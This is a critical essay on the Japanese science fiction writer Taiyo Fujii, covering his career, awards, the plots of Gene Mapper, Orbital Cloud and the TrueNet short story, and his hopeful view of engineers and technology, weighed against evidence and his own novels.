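# Taiyo Fujii's near-future science fiction: engineers as heroes, hope about technology, and what critics make of it

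## Who is Taiyo Fujii, and what kind of science fiction is this?

Taiyo Fujii (born 1971) is a Japanese science fiction writer whose stories are set a few years or decades ahead, with programmers, engineers and technicians as the main characters. He began writing fiction at about forty. His biography at Future SF, a magazine that published one of his stories in English, lists earlier work in stage design, desktop publishing, exhibition graphics and software development. His two best-known novels are *Gene Mapper*, about a designer of genetically engineered crops that start to fail in the field, and *Orbital Cloud*, in which the owner of a small website that forecasts shooting stars notices something odd in orbit. From 2015 to 2018 he headed Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, a professional authors' association.

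### From software to novels

Fujii traces the idea of writing a novel to the months after the earthquake and nuclear accident of 2011. In the Gizmodo interview *Technology Will Save Our Future, According To Japanese SF Author Taiyo Fujii*, he recalled downloading a dozen novel-writing apps to his iPhone and working on the book during his commute. He had never written a story and, by his own account, knew nothing about point of view or any other part of the craft, so he designed *Gene Mapper* like a first-person shooter, a video game seen through the character's eyes. When he showed the first three chapters to a friend, the friend told him he was writing a hard-boiled techno-thriller, because a first-person narrator told the whole story. Fujii then reread his favorite novels to see how their authors had handled this kind of narration. The first draft took six months.

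Fujii wanted to publish it as an e-book that followed the conventions of Japanese print, in which novels traditionally run in vertical columns. EPUB 3.0, a new version of the standard e-book format, supported these conventions, but nobody had yet released software for reading such files. So he built his own test environment from WebKit, the engine inside several web browsers, added a packaging system in the programming language Ruby, and kept revising the text inside it. Future SF's biography says he published in a digital format of his own design, but by Fujii's account the format was a public standard and he built the tools to use it early.

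The timing helped Fujii a good deal. Rakuten Kobo, an e-book store, opened in Japan in 2012 just as he finished the second draft, and *Gene Mapper* became a bestseller there next to books by Philip K. Dick and Arthur C. Clarke. Fujii told Gizmodo that his was the only new title among them. Amazon's Kindle store followed three months later. Publicity for his books calls *Gene Mapper* Amazon Japan's number one Kindle bestseller of 2012, but Fujii says it won the fiction category of a contest for the best Kindle book of the year. The market was very young, and sales were respectable rather than huge. The Japan Times put them at more than 10,000 copies in a June 2015 profile.

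That was enough for Hayakawa, one of Japan's two dedicated publishers of genre fiction, to contact Fujii and ask for a longer version. Fujii had labeled the self-published text "core", and he called the expanded 2013 novel "full build", as a developer might name a complete release of a program. The novel was nominated for both of the main Japanese science fiction awards. In 2015 Haikasoru, the American company VIZ Media's imprint for Japanese science fiction, published an English translation.

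### The books and the awards

The dates and plots below for books up to 2019 come from The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Fujii Taiyō*. Fujii described the last two books to Gizmodo while he was still writing them.

- *Gene Mapper* (2012, expanded 2013) is about espionage and sabotage in genetically modified crops, in a world where a tightly policed network called TrueNet has replaced the collapsed Internet.
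- *Orbital Cloud* (2014) pits amateurs, space agencies and spies against terrorists who control a swarm of small spacecraft.
- *Underground Market* (online 2013, book 2015) looks at what might happen if a government offered tax breaks for using electronic currencies.
- *Big Data Connect* (2015) is a police novel in which criminals find and stalk their victims through online metadata, and detectives turn out to have much the same methods.
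- *A Fair War* (2017) collects shorter fiction.
- *Hello World* (2018) follows hackers whose ad blocker proves able to filter out government propaganda.
- *Tokyo no Ko* (serial 2017, book 2019) sends a "retired" teenage parkour specialist, living under a purchased identity, to look for a missing Vietnamese immigrant on the former site of the Tokyo Olympics.
- *One More Nuke*, which Fujii had begun as a serial by 2015, concerns an attack with an atomic bomb during the 2020 Olympics.
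- *Man-Kind* is military science fiction about a soldier who operates firearms in a near future governed by just war theory, the body of ethical thought on when and how it is permissible to fight.

*Man-Kind* ran in Hayakawa's *S-F Magazine* from August 2017 to August 2021, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Seiun Award* entry.

*Orbital Cloud* established Fujii's reputation in Japan. It won the 2014 Nihon SF Taisho and the 2015 Seiun Award for best Japanese novel, and *S-F Magazine* ranked it first in its "Best SF of 2014". VIZ Media called this a rare triple crown in a press release that SciFi Japan ran as *Award Winning Sci-Fi Novel Orbital Cloud Debuts From VIZ Media*. The prize names cause some confusion in English because *Seiun* means "nebula", but Loo (2022), in *Evangelion, Irina*, a news report for Anime News Network, explains that the Seiun is closer to the American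 Hugo Award, since the members of an annual fan convention vote on it. The Nihon SF Taisho, which belongs to the writers' association that Fujii later led, is the rough counterpart of the American Nebula. Some English biographies call it the Japan SF Grand Prize.

*Man-Kind* shared the Seiun in 2022 with Keisuke Makino's series *Irina: The Vampire Cosmonaut*. Fujii was often shortlisted in the years before. Locus' *2020 Seiun Awards Winners* (2020) includes *Tokyo no Ko* among the nominees, and Indian Anime Network's list of the following year's results includes both *One More Nuke* and a short story, "Clearing the Galaxy".

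Some of these honors deserve somewhat less weight because of their ties to Hayakawa. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction remarks that so many Seiun Awards go to Hayakawa's books, or to stories from its magazine, that a cynic might call them the Hayakawa Awards. Hayakawa published *Orbital Cloud*, serialized *Man-Kind*, and owns the magazine that ranked *Orbital Cloud* first for the year. The Taisho is a better sign of what other writers thought. In 2019 *Hello World* also won Fujii the Yoshikawa Eiji award for new writers, which Future SF describes as a mainstream literary honor.

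### How near the future is

Near-future science fiction takes place a few years to a few decades ahead, in a world built from technology that exists or is in development. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *near-future* entry defines the setting as one that readers should recognize as similar to their own, with only moderate differences in technology. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Near Future* entry describes the near future as "a world which is imminently real", whereas far-future stories tend to look back on a transformed world with detachment and even nostalgia.

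Fujii mostly works at the short end of that range. *Orbital Cloud*, published in 2014, is set in 2020, and *Underground Market* and *Tokyo no Ko* are each set about five years after publication. *Gene Mapper* is set further ahead. James Nicoll notes in *Reviews by Contributor* that its seed companies promise to feed twelve billion people. The world's population in 2012 was about seven billion.

Fujii sets these novels so close to the present that readers can already compare them with what happened. *Tokyo no Ko* imagines the aftermath of the 2020 Olympics, which actually opened in 2021. *One More Nuke* reached the Seiun shortlist only after the year of its imagined attack had ended. In *Orbital Cloud*, a billionaire and his daughter prepare to check in to an orbital hotel in 2020 to promote private space tourism. SpaceX flew its first orbital crew of private civilians in 2021, though not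 to a hotel, and that flight was nominated in the Seiun's open category the year *Man-Kind* won. These comparisons test Fujii's dates more than his sense of how technical systems go wrong.

### Hard science fiction, technothriller, cyberpunk

Critics and publishers use several other labels for Fujii, and more than one can apply to the same book because the labels describe different things.

The plot of hard science fiction depends on science and engineering that the author means to be accurate. The critic P. Schuyler Miller brought the term into use in 1957. The usual modern definition, which Fancyclopedia's *Hard and Soft SF* takes from the novelist Allen Steele, is fiction with "established or carefully extrapolated science as its backbone". VIZ Media sold *Orbital Cloud* under this label, with an endorsement from the American writer Ken Liu, who called it one of the best hard science fiction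 novels of the year. Publishers' praise is weak evidence, but the label has some basis. In an interview with the publisher, VIZ Media's *A Positive Future Prevails in Orbital Cloud*, Fujii said that papers by JAXA, Japan's space agency, gave him the idea for the novel's central device, a space tether. This is a spacecraft made of two units with a line between them, which moves in orbit without propellant. He added that someone from JAXA came to him while he was writing and asked how his version worked.

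A technothriller is ordinarily a thriller whose danger and solution both depend on technical detail, and this is presumably the sense Fujii's friend had in mind when he read the first chapters of *Gene Mapper*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Technothriller* entry defines the word much more narrowly, as fiction that treats science as either a menace or a fetish and uses an invention to set off a chase without exploring how that invention would change the world. Under this definition, any novel in which future science plays a central role is science fiction instead. Yet the same encyclopedia's entry on Fujii places him "largely in the Technothriller mode", which is consistent only if the word is used loosely there, for the pace and the plotting. The strict sense fits *Gene Mapper* badly because its engineered crops and its replacement for the Internet shape the lives of everyone in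 the book, and most of that would be unnecessary if the story only needed something for spies to steal.

Cyberpunk took shape in the 1980s, typically with stories about hackers and outsiders in a networked world run by powerful companies. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) set the pattern. Its hero, Case, is a washed-up hacker who can send his mind into "the matrix", a virtual space formed by the world's data networks, and who gets drawn into a conspiracy involving artificial intelligences. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk* entry, "punk" refers to an attitude that is young, streetwise, alienated and offensive to the establishment.

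That comparison is understandable, because Fujii writes about networks, corporate secrets and augmented reality, meaning computer images and information laid over what a person sees of the real world. But Case is a criminal for hire, whereas Fujii's central characters tend to be the people who keep a system running or clean up after it. The encyclopedia calls them technicians and "janitorial figures", left to deal with zombie apps and old code that nobody has switched off. Critics disagree about whether Fujii is a late cyberpunk writer or something else.

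### What English readers can see

Most criticism of Fujii in English rests on a small part of his work. Only two of the novels have complete English editions. Jim Hubbert translated *Gene Mapper* (2015), which runs to 237 pages, and Timothy Silver translated *Orbital Cloud* (2017), which runs to 520, as Big Sky Library's *Taiyo Fujii* records. A few shorter pieces have followed the novels into English:

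- "Violation of the TrueNet Security Act" (2015), which shares its setting with *Gene Mapper* and appeared in the magazine *Lightspeed*
- "A Fair War" (2016), the title story of the 2017 collection
- "Eternal Boiler" (2019)
- an excerpt from one chapter of *Hello World* (2020)
- "Just Like Migratory Birds" (2021), which first appeared in Chinese.

Nicoll, for example, has reviewed only two of Fujii's books on his website, the two translated novels. The main exception in English is *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, whose entry discusses the Japanese books as far as *Tokyo no Ko*, though it gives each only a few lines.

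The gap affects any judgment of Fujii's outlook. Both translated novels came out in Japanese in 2014 or earlier, so a critic who relies on them knows Fujii's early work and very little of what followed. Some of the untranslated books also have less cheerful premises. In *Big Data Connect*, the police can watch people by much the same means as the criminals they are chasing, and the "scholarships" in *Tokyo no Ko* amount to contracts for indentured labor. Those books may well end in hope too, but readers who don't know Japanese can't read them to find out.

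## What do the engineers do when networks and machines fail?

Fujii's plots usually start when someone in a fairly minor job notices a system behaving strangely. The problem turns out to go far beyond that job, and the person who found it ends up trying to fix it. The books differ in who caused the problem and how much of it remains at the end.

### The rice field with a logo in it

*Gene Mapper* takes place in 2036, almost two decades after a plant disease called red rust starved ten million people in Asia and the Internet collapsed. The company L&B now sells designed rice in place of the vulnerable natural strains, and TrueNet has replaced the Internet. Both replacements are supposed to be safer and are much more tightly controlled. People salvage lost or hidden data from the surviving fragments of the old Internet.

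The hero, Mamoru Hayashida, adjusts the colors of crop plants so that a whole field displays logos and certification marks to imaging satellites, according to SF in Translation's *Gene Mapper by Taiyo Fujii*. Anyone in the world can look at the images and feel assured that the crop is healthy. Then the marks start to degrade at Mother Mekong, the showcase site for L&B's new rice, SR06.

The cause of the failure matters more than the damage. Nicoll's *Grain for Grain, Sun and Rain* gives two possible causes. An old strain of rice, vulnerable to red rust, may have got into the field despite the wide buffer zone around it. Or SR06 may have changed back into its vulnerable predecessor, which would be far worse, because the police can arrest saboteurs but a hidden flaw in the seed could doom millions. Hayashida travels to Ho Chi Minh City to investigate with Takashi Kurokawa, who was once harmed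 by engineered food, and a hacker called Yagodo. They learn that activists opposed to genetic engineering have released a strange grasshopper into the field, and Hayashida eventually realizes that one of the saboteurs is much closer to the investigation than he thought.

L&B wants the logos back before the next satellite pass, so Hayashida has to repair the field while hiding the failure, and the two tasks conflict. People judge the safety of their food by a picture that the seller designed, and if L&B restores it quickly enough, nobody outside will know that anything went wrong. Even the book's virtual-reality meetings run on code that controls what participants can disclose. Neither reviewer reveals what Hayashida finally does with his knowledge, but Nicoll explains that he acts on the belief that nobody can wish a technology away once it exists, so he tries to steer events in the least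 bad direction open to him. Nicoll also notes that nothing guarantees the world won't fall into ecological ruin a week after the book ends.

### A zombie comes back to life

"Violation of the TrueNet Security Act" returns to the Internet's collapse and explains it more fully. Fujii told Lupo in *Author Spotlight* that the idea came to him when his fingers remembered an old password for his web server. The narrator, Minami Takasawa, is a programmer past forty whose skills date from before the collapse. He works nights in the security department of a Tokyo company, tracking "zombies", abandoned Internet services that still run on forgotten servers, sending mail to dead addresses and perhaps money to closed accounts.

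In Lightspeed's *Violation of the TrueNet Security Act*, people call the collapse the Lockout. Search engines wiped every computer and phone they could reach, then took over the world's bandwidth. In *Gene Mapper*, by Nicoll's account, a thinly disguised Google did this by accident, but characters in the story still argue about government plots and terrorism twenty years later. TrueNet admits only machines that can identify themselves with quantum digital signatures, which servers from before the Lockout supposedly can't produce. The law requires a human to sign off on each zombie before the company asks the server's administrator to shut it down. Takasawa considers this a waste of time, since the zombies seem harmless and the signatures keep them out anyway.

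One night the list of more than three hundred zombies includes SocialPay, a small payment service that Takasawa wrote as a graduation project. He removes it from the list because he wants to see it again, and this defeats the human check.

Takasawa connects to the old server through Meshnet, a legal wireless network, and discovers that something has been rewriting his code. The version number is above 3.8 billion and rises by about 1,500 in five seconds. The edits come from the address that appeared on his own laptop after the Lockout wiped it. He works out that the editor is the search company's data recovery program, still running after twenty years. It uses evolutionary algorithms, changing code at random, testing the results, keeping what works and changing that again. It has made no progress with SocialPay. Every test produces the same "server not found" error because the server on the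 other end is gone, but the program keeps changing the code.

Takasawa can see this at once. He is sure that such an old server can't handle the encryption, so he ignores a companion's warning that the connection would be illegal and points SocialPay at payment services on TrueNet. But the recovery program has already tested quantum code among its billions of versions, and SocialPay gets through almost immediately. The payments still fail because the account details are nonsense, but the program behind the Lockout now has a way into the network that replaced the Internet.

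The debugging is good, but its result is alarming. Chen, the brilliant younger colleague who guided Takasawa to the fault, turns out to have wanted this result. He belongs to Anonymous, the group that runs Meshnet, and has arranged for the police to arrest the companion in Takasawa's place. Now he wants Takasawa to connect more zombies and teach the recovery program how money moves. Takasawa understands the risk of another Lockout. He wonders what will happen if the program gets into the real economy, asks himself "Was it my job to care?" and decides to go on.

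Fujii sides with him. He told Lupo that he had added some grit to the story but that "at the same time I was Minami", and that he cheered for the world to come. A reader can reasonably be less optimistic, because by the last page the engineer has removed the only working barrier and nobody has replaced it.

### An odd reading in orbit

The trouble in *Orbital Cloud* is deliberate from the start. Nicoll points out that in the novel's 2020 only governments and billionaires can put things into orbit, but a motivated amateur can watch what is up there. The plot depends on this imbalance. Kazumi Kimura, who runs the shooting-star forecast site Meteor News, is one of these amateurs. Publishers Weekly mentions his gift for calculating orbits in his head.

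In VIZ's *Orbital Cloud*, Kazumi notices from data on the second stage of SAFIR 3, an Iranian rocket, that the debris is accelerating. A spent stage has no working engine and should slowly sink as the thin upper air drags on it. According to Strange Horizons, Kazumi's first thought is that the story could bring more traffic to his site. Ozzy Cunningham, a rich amateur stargazer in the Seychelles, spots the same movement, nicknames the object "the Rod from God" and posts his images on his blog. Rumors spread online that it is a weapon aimed at the International Space Station. Daryl Freeman, a staff sergeant at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that tracks objects in orbit, starts his own investigation.

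The rocket stage is a decoy. North Korea has put thousands of small space tethers into orbit, disguising the launches as failures, and a cloud of them is pushing the stage around.

### How a wire can move a spacecraft

A space tether of this kind is electrodynamic, meaning that it gets its thrust from an electric current and a magnetic field. When current flows through a wire in a magnetic field, the field pushes the wire sideways. Electric motors work on this principle. In orbit the field is Earth's own, and for a straight line at right angles to it the rule is simple:

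force = current × length × field strength

To illustrate with figures that are not the novel's, suppose a one-kilometer line carries a current of one ampere in low orbit, where Earth's magnetic field is roughly 30 millionths of a tesla. The force is 1 × 1,000 × 0.00003 = 0.03 newtons, about the weight of three one-yen coins. If the whole craft has a mass of 10 kilograms, its speed changes by 0.003 meters per second every second, or about 11 meters per second after an hour of steady pushing in one direction. It can continue for months without running out of fuel.

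The craft does need electrical power. Its motion through the field generates a voltage in the line, about 230 volts in this example. If that voltage drives the current, the craft gains electricity and loses height. To climb, it must use at least 230 watts from solar panels or batteries to drive the current the other way. It also has to complete the circuit through the thin electrified gas around Earth, by firing electrons from one end of the line and collecting them at the other. A tether that spins end over end, like the ones in the novel, would have to reverse its current every half turn, or the pushes would cancel out.

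Lunan (2025), in a review for *The Orkney News*, recalls that the Space Shuttle deployed two tethers in the 1990s. Both tests partly failed, which he blames on faulty manufacture. Satellites have released many more since, and some worked completely. Fujii goes further beyond existing technology by imagining a swarm of thousands of short tethers that maneuver together like a flock of starlings.

The novel's prologue gives a modest example of this. In the excerpt at thevergetoday.pages.dev, *Read an excerpt from Taiyo Fujii’s upcoming sci-fi novel, Orbital Cloud*, a young Iranian researcher drives into a field outside Tehran in 2015 with his forty-second test device, two Tupperware boxes joined by a wire, with AA batteries, a homemade circuit and an electron gun that took the last of his money. He sends it up to twenty miles under a plastic balloon. The balloon bursts, the boxes fall, and the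 current in the wire shifts them about two hundred meters off course. Wind would normally carry a falling box much farther than that, and the scene doesn't explain how he separates the two effects. He records the signal on a cassette and decodes it with a pencil and a calculator that he bought with a loan from relatives.

### Why Shiraishi attacks

The researcher, Jamshed Jahanshah, writes up his theory in a thesis that falls into North Korean hands. It reaches Ageha Shiraishi, a Japanese engineer who used to work for JAXA and had a talent for finding software bugs. JAXA's directors took no interest in Shiraishi's ideas, and the bureaucracy disgusted him. He now works for North Korea and has a plan he calls the "Great Leap For the Rest of the World".

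Shiraishi believes that the space powers have taken over Earth's orbit and shut everybody else out, so he plans to clear it. His tethers will hit satellites and space stations at low speed, so that they stop working or spin out of control and fall into the atmosphere. Lunan contrasts this with the anti-satellite weapons that the superpowers and China have tested, which shatter their targets and scatter debris. The gentler method suits his aim, since newcomers couldn't use an orbit full of fragments either. But he expects satellites carrying radioactive material to come down on populated countries, and he accepts this, along with the deaths of the billionaire Ronnie Smark and his daughter Judy, who are staying in Smark's new orbital hotel.

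Shiraishi's grievance is sound. Fujii supports it in the prologue, where Jahanshah skips meals to pay for his experiments and daydreams about going to America. Someone with his ability in a richer country would have had investors. But Shiraishi's plan to fix this is flawed. Sekiguchi, a Chinese spy who poses as a JAXA official, tells him that the engineers he wants to save will end up "reinventing the wheel with fewer resources and worse technology." Shiraishi answers that he will supply them with better ideas. Yet his best idea so far came from Jahanshah, who is stunned to learn that someone has stolen and built it. Shiraishi's sponsors don't share his goal either. By Lunan's account, the plan would give North Korea and Iran control of low and middle orbit and keep their rivals out, so access to space would still be unequal.

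Shiraishi is as skilled as anyone opposing him, and he is reacting to a real injustice. By making the attacker a neglected engineer rather than a general or a fanatic, Fujii makes it hard to read the novel as a claim that people can be trusted with the world just because they have technical skill.

### The room in Seattle

Kazumi works with Akari Numata, a gifted programmer and his partner at Meteor News, and North Korean agents are soon after both of them. Sekiguchi and a real JAXA official get them out of their shared office in Tokyo and on to the United States. In a Seattle hotel room, they set up a command center with two CIA officers and people from NORAD. The two JAXA men, one of them still a spy, go to Tehran to confront Jahanshah, who agrees to help. The equipment is often ordinary. Lingen, in *Orbital Cloud, by Taiyo Fujii*, is struck by how many Raspberry Pis, which are very cheap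 small computers, appear in the story.

Each person has knowledge that the others lack. Kazumi can read orbits, and Jahanshah understands the tether better than anyone except Shiraishi. Akari turns out to be Shiraishi's niece and former protégée, so once she recognizes him she can predict how he will think. Together they identify three separate clouds of tethers. Barnes & Noble's *Orbital Cloud Sets a New Standard for Sci-Fi Spy Adventures* observes that these people have trained for years for their work, and that even the spies are fallible.

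Part of the engineers' work is to correct a false story. Western news agencies all use the same commercial program to translate the North Korean leader's speeches into English. Shiraishi's side corrupts it with code hidden in a cat food ad, so that one of the leader's stock phrases comes out as a vague reference to the Rod from God. Nobody who depends on the program can see that it has failed. The CIA and NORAD then consider shooting down a rocket stage that isn't the real threat, while countries that read the speeches in other languages can't understand why the Americans are so alarmed. Meanwhile the tethers knock out all five of Japan's working surveillance satellites.

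The engineers find out what is happening, but they don't stop it by themselves. According to Lunan, the U.S. Air Force fires an anti-satellite missile from an F-15 at the supposed Rod from God, using a 1980s system that it was about to retire, and the electromagnetic pulse happens to disable the tethers. Kazumi tries to persuade Shiraishi, telling him that the tether is a dream come true that deserves a better use and asking him to come and show the world what he can do. Strange Horizons, which doesn't reveal the ending, says that Shiraishi and Jahanshah remain caught in circumstances that neither technology nor admirers can free them from. After the satellites are saved, access to orbit is still as unequal as it was before.

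### When the network works as designed

In two of the untranslated novels, the danger is what a working network lets people do, more than a breakdown. In *Big Data Connect*, criminals and police both work from metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Engineers can't solve this by fixing a bug, because the system works as it should for both sides, so somebody has to decide what the police may look at.

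The hackers in *Hello World* have more power. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, their propaganda-filtering ad blocker has revolutionary effects in several countries once fake news, spam and subliminal advertising disappear from screens. The encyclopedia traces the idea to the TrueNet story, in which people wear augmented-reality contact lenses to dull the world around them. Takasawa's lenses black out billboards and turn passersby into faceless gray figures. He filters only his own view, whereas a widely used blocker makes the same choice for everyone who installs it. Whoever writes its rules decides what counts as propaganda, which gives a few programmers a good deal of influence, even if they use it well.

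### AI and automated weapons

AI is a much smaller theme in Fujii's fiction than networks. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes his main subject as the "joys and sorrows of Internet connectivity", and its entry doesn't discuss AI.

The TrueNet story is the main exception, though its characters disagree about whether the recovery program qualifies. Takasawa insists that it only produces random revisions and is not an AI, then notices that he has started calling it "they". Chen expects it to develop "astonishing intelligence" once it can use TrueNet's computing power. The story's Japanese title was "Collaboration", which is how both men come to see their work with the program. Nothing in the story suggests that the program means harm. Takasawa admires it as "the ideal software engineer" because it pursues whatever goal it has and never gives up, but that persistence also makes it dangerous.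 Fujii's heroes are useful because they persist at narrow tasks too, but they can usually stop and ask what the task is for. The recovery program spent twenty years on a payment service with nobody left to pay, and the Lockout may have come from the same single-mindedness on a larger scale.

In *Saiensu Fikushon 2016 (Haikasoru)*, montsamu (2017) describes "A Fair War" as a novella about drones, augmented-reality games and terrorism in near-future China, with close attention to the country's ethnic minorities. Its weapons combine cheap drones, bombs and facial recognition, so a small group can pick out and attack large numbers of individual victims. At least the recognition of targets is automated, although a person may still choose who goes on the list. Fujii imagines military countermeasures, but the possible solution comes from political and social thinking. The Japanese title, *Kōsei-teki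 Sentō Kihan*, which means roughly "fair rules of combat", also suggests this. An engineer can build a better defense against one type of drone, but the parts are so cheap that the next attacker can build another type.

*Man-Kind* returns to the rules of war at novel length. From Fujii's short description of it to Gizmodo, English readers can learn only that a human handles weapons under some set of rules. Fujii doesn't say whether any weapon in the book selects its own targets, so the description isn't enough to establish his view on human control of automated weapons.

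## Why does Fujii write hopeful futures with engineers as heroes?

Fujii thinks technology will keep making life better and that engineers deserve much of the credit. He gave his reasons in interviews with Gizmodo and Lupo in 2015 and with Viz Media in 2017. He sounded more worried in Amazing Stories' *SF Unbound Interviewed Taiyo Fujii on COVID-19* (2020), which came from a science fiction column in the Chinese newspaper *Literary Gazette*. He has finished *Man-Kind* since then, so his views may have changed.

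### The Sorcerer's Apprentice

Viz Media asked Fujii why he wrote positive science fiction when dystopias were so popular. He answered with an argument about a story pattern he called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the Goethe poem that Disney adapted in *Fantasia*. In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, doesn't know how to stop it, and floods the house before his master returns. In the science fiction version, a scientist or engineer gains too much power and uses it carelessly.

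His argument has five steps:

1. Many great works of science fiction have used this pattern to dramatize the downside of science, and a dystopian setting suits it.
2. In these stories the "magic" usually gets out of control because the main character is too young, too poor or doesn't care enough.
3. Real life isn't like this. Problems do occur, even with engineers on the job, but engineers and scientists stop many of them before they become critical.
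4. People don't work that hard out of despair. They do it because they want the future to be better than the past.
5. So Fujii sets his novels in as positive a future as he can.

Most of the argument depends on the third step, where Fujii makes a strong claim and a weaker one. The strong claim, that careless inventors don't lose control in reality, is wrong if he means it literally. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to spread quietly through the early Internet. It copied itself much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. Morris was young and careless, like the apprentice. But programmers at several universities took the program apart and sent out fixes within about a day, which is the kind of work Fujii had in mind.

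His weaker claim, that engineers stop many problems early, is much easier to believe. It is hard for outsiders to check, because prevented accidents rarely make the news, and that gives a novelist a good reason to write about the work. But the claim isn't much reason to expect a good future, since engineers can catch many faults and still miss a catastrophic one.

The fourth step is about motives, but Fujii's characters have more ordinary ones. Kazumi first thinks about traffic to his website, Hayashida has a client who wants its logos back, and Takasawa is curious about a program he wrote as a student. None of them sets out to improve the world. This probably makes the books more convincing than the interview, since many people keep systems running because it's their job.

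The last step doesn't strictly follow from the others, because a hopeful engineer can live in a terrible world and might be needed more there. *Gene Mapper* itself takes place after a famine, so Fujii's "as positive as I can" evidently allows for grim settings.

### Is the world getting better?

Fujii's first answer to Viz Media was simpler, "Because science has made us happy." He said he lived in the best world ever, with less violence and poverty than before. He has also said that modern medicine saved his family, and that his son would not have survived childbirth a few decades earlier. He told Gizmodo the same was true of his wife.

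Fujii is right about poverty. By the World Bank's measure, about four in ten people lived in extreme poverty in the early 1980s, and roughly one in ten did when he spoke. The trend in violence is less clear. Murder has become rarer in many countries over the long run, but wars killed more people in the mid-2010s than a decade earlier, and war deaths rose again in 2022 with the fighting in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Science is also only one cause of these trends. China's economic reforms, for example, probably reduced poverty as much as any single invention did.

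A long run of improvement also doesn't rule out a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet. Fujii imagines such a disaster in *Gene Mapper*, where red rust abruptly ends a period of plenty that the book's first readers were still living in.

### The case for engineered crops

Fujii is most specific about risk when he discusses genetic engineering. He told Gizmodo that *Gene Mapper* grew out of a news item about an agricultural laboratory's new method for developing organic crops. He said the researchers used genetic engineering to find the DNA they wanted, then crossed plants in an ordinary test field to get seeds that carried it. Some people still call these crops organic.

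Fujii thought this was dangerous. He asked how the laboratory dealt with mutations elsewhere in the plant's DNA, and whether even the target DNA was safe. He thinks breeders who already know which DNA they want should engineer it into the crop directly, because that changes only the genes they have chosen.

Fujii has a point that genetic engineering is more precise than breeding. Crossing two plants reshuffles thousands of genes, while an engineer may change only a few. But much of what breeders shuffle has been in food plants for generations, and engineering can also cause unintended changes, for instance when new DNA lands in the middle of a useful gene. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the engineered crops then on sale and found no substantiated evidence that they were riskier to eat than conventional ones. That is good evidence against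 the common fear of engineered food, but it doesn't support Fujii's suggestion that engineered food is safer.

The novel is less reassuring than the interview, because L&B's engineered rice may have undergone the kind of unexpected mutation that Fujii feared in crossed plants. The breeding method also matters less when so many people depend on one company's seed, since a hidden flaw would be as dangerous in a crossed plant as in an engineered one.

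### The people behind *Orbital Cloud*

Fujii based his hopeful engineers partly on real people. He told Viz Media that *Orbital Cloud* was inspired by the International Space Apps Challenge, an annual NASA hackathon held around the world, where volunteers spend a day or two building software together. Fujii organized a team called Our Sphere, which worked on showing satellite orbits in 3D in a web browser. He met hundreds of space fans from many countries and decided to write a novel about them.

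Isana Kashiwai, the friend who had invited him, became the model for Kazumi. Kashiwai was developing GoogleSatTrack, which tracked satellites on Google Maps. Fujii saw an early version and later saw it on screens in the Space Shuttle's control center. He described it as a small web app that helped people feel close to outer space and made many of them happy.

So the most surprising thing about Kazumi, that professionals come to rely on one enthusiast's small website, has some basis in fact. Fujii made up the rest, and nothing he said about GoogleSatTrack suggests that it ever prevented a disaster. A hackathon also attracts people who will give up a weekend to build something without pay, so the hopeful engineers one meets there are a poor guide to engineers in general.

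Fujii can be enthusiastic about a space project even if it might not succeed. When Viz Media asked which projects he would like to see, he put the space elevator first, a cable that vehicles would climb to reach orbit, running from the ground to a counterweight far above the Earth. He admitted it might not work as an actual engineering project, but said he would love to see plans made. He also intended to set a novel in the counterweight, where another intelligence would contact humanity.

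### Where he is more careful

When Gizmodo asked whether technology could deliver a better future, Fujii said "Yes!" but added that it could also kill people, eliminate jobs or just make us sad. He still expected tomorrow to be better "overall". That may not help someone whose job has disappeared much, and Fujii seems to have seen the problem, because he ended by hoping for a world in which everyone could share the benefits. He didn't explain how to bring that about.

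He was more cautious with Lupo, who asked whether he had been tempted to make the TrueNet story grittier. Fujii replied that people live with technology everywhere, all the time, and that he wanted to show how we "stand resolutely in a technology-flooded world." This is a smaller hope than the one he expressed to Gizmodo, because people can stand firm without expecting technology to do any good.

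He also told Lupo about something technology had taken from him. He said he had built the story's world in layers because we already live in a layered world, and some of the layers have sunk. He once had an account on a Japanese social network that lost out to Twitter, and his old persona vanished with it. The loss was minor, but nothing had broken, so no engineer could have prevented it by doing better work.

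Fujii's COVID-19 interview with Amazing Stories contains both his most generous view of the public and his most detailed worry about scientists. He said almost every country had listened to scientists, even though quarantine was certain to damage the economy. People washed their hands, kept their distance and met online. He contrasted this with science fiction, where governors and citizens often laugh at scientific warnings and end up in a crisis. He limited his praise to the first phase of the pandemic and to what people believed "at least today". Even so, it was generous, given that Brazil's president had dismissed the disease as a "little flu" in March 2020.

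Fujii worried about how vaccine development was changing. Until January 2020, he said, developers had to start with infected animals or human tissue and search thousands of proteins for the right antibody. The careful trial and error taught them discipline. Now a computer simulation could propose the candidates first, and laboratory scientists only had to confirm them. Fujii feared that these scientists would lose responsibility for the work, and that their discipline and ethics would no longer guide it. He thought the people running the simulations would develop their own ethic, but that this might take a generation.

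He was partly right about the method. Companies designed the first COVID-19 vaccines from the virus's published genetic sequence, some within days. But laboratory scientists did not just become checkers. The vaccines still had to pass animal tests and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and regulators could refuse any that failed. Such rules can protect people while a new profession is learning to be careful.

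Fujii's advice was to watch science and "disclose worries about science without hesitation". He added that reading or writing science fiction was good training for this, which gives the genre a purpose besides encouraging engineers.

### Do his own books support the argument?

Shiraishi, the attacker in *Orbital Cloud*, is an obvious problem for Fujii's 2017 argument, since he is neither inexperienced nor careless. Fujii could fairly reply that the argument was about accidents, and that he never claimed skill makes people good. But then the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, which causes most of the trouble in the novel. His remark to Gizmodo about sharing the benefits of technology is more relevant, because Shiraishi attacks on behalf of people who don't get a share.

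Jahanshah fits the apprentice pattern better than Shiraishi. He is young and poor, and he loses control of his invention, but only because other people steal it. Fujii changes the usual story by making the apprentice innocent.

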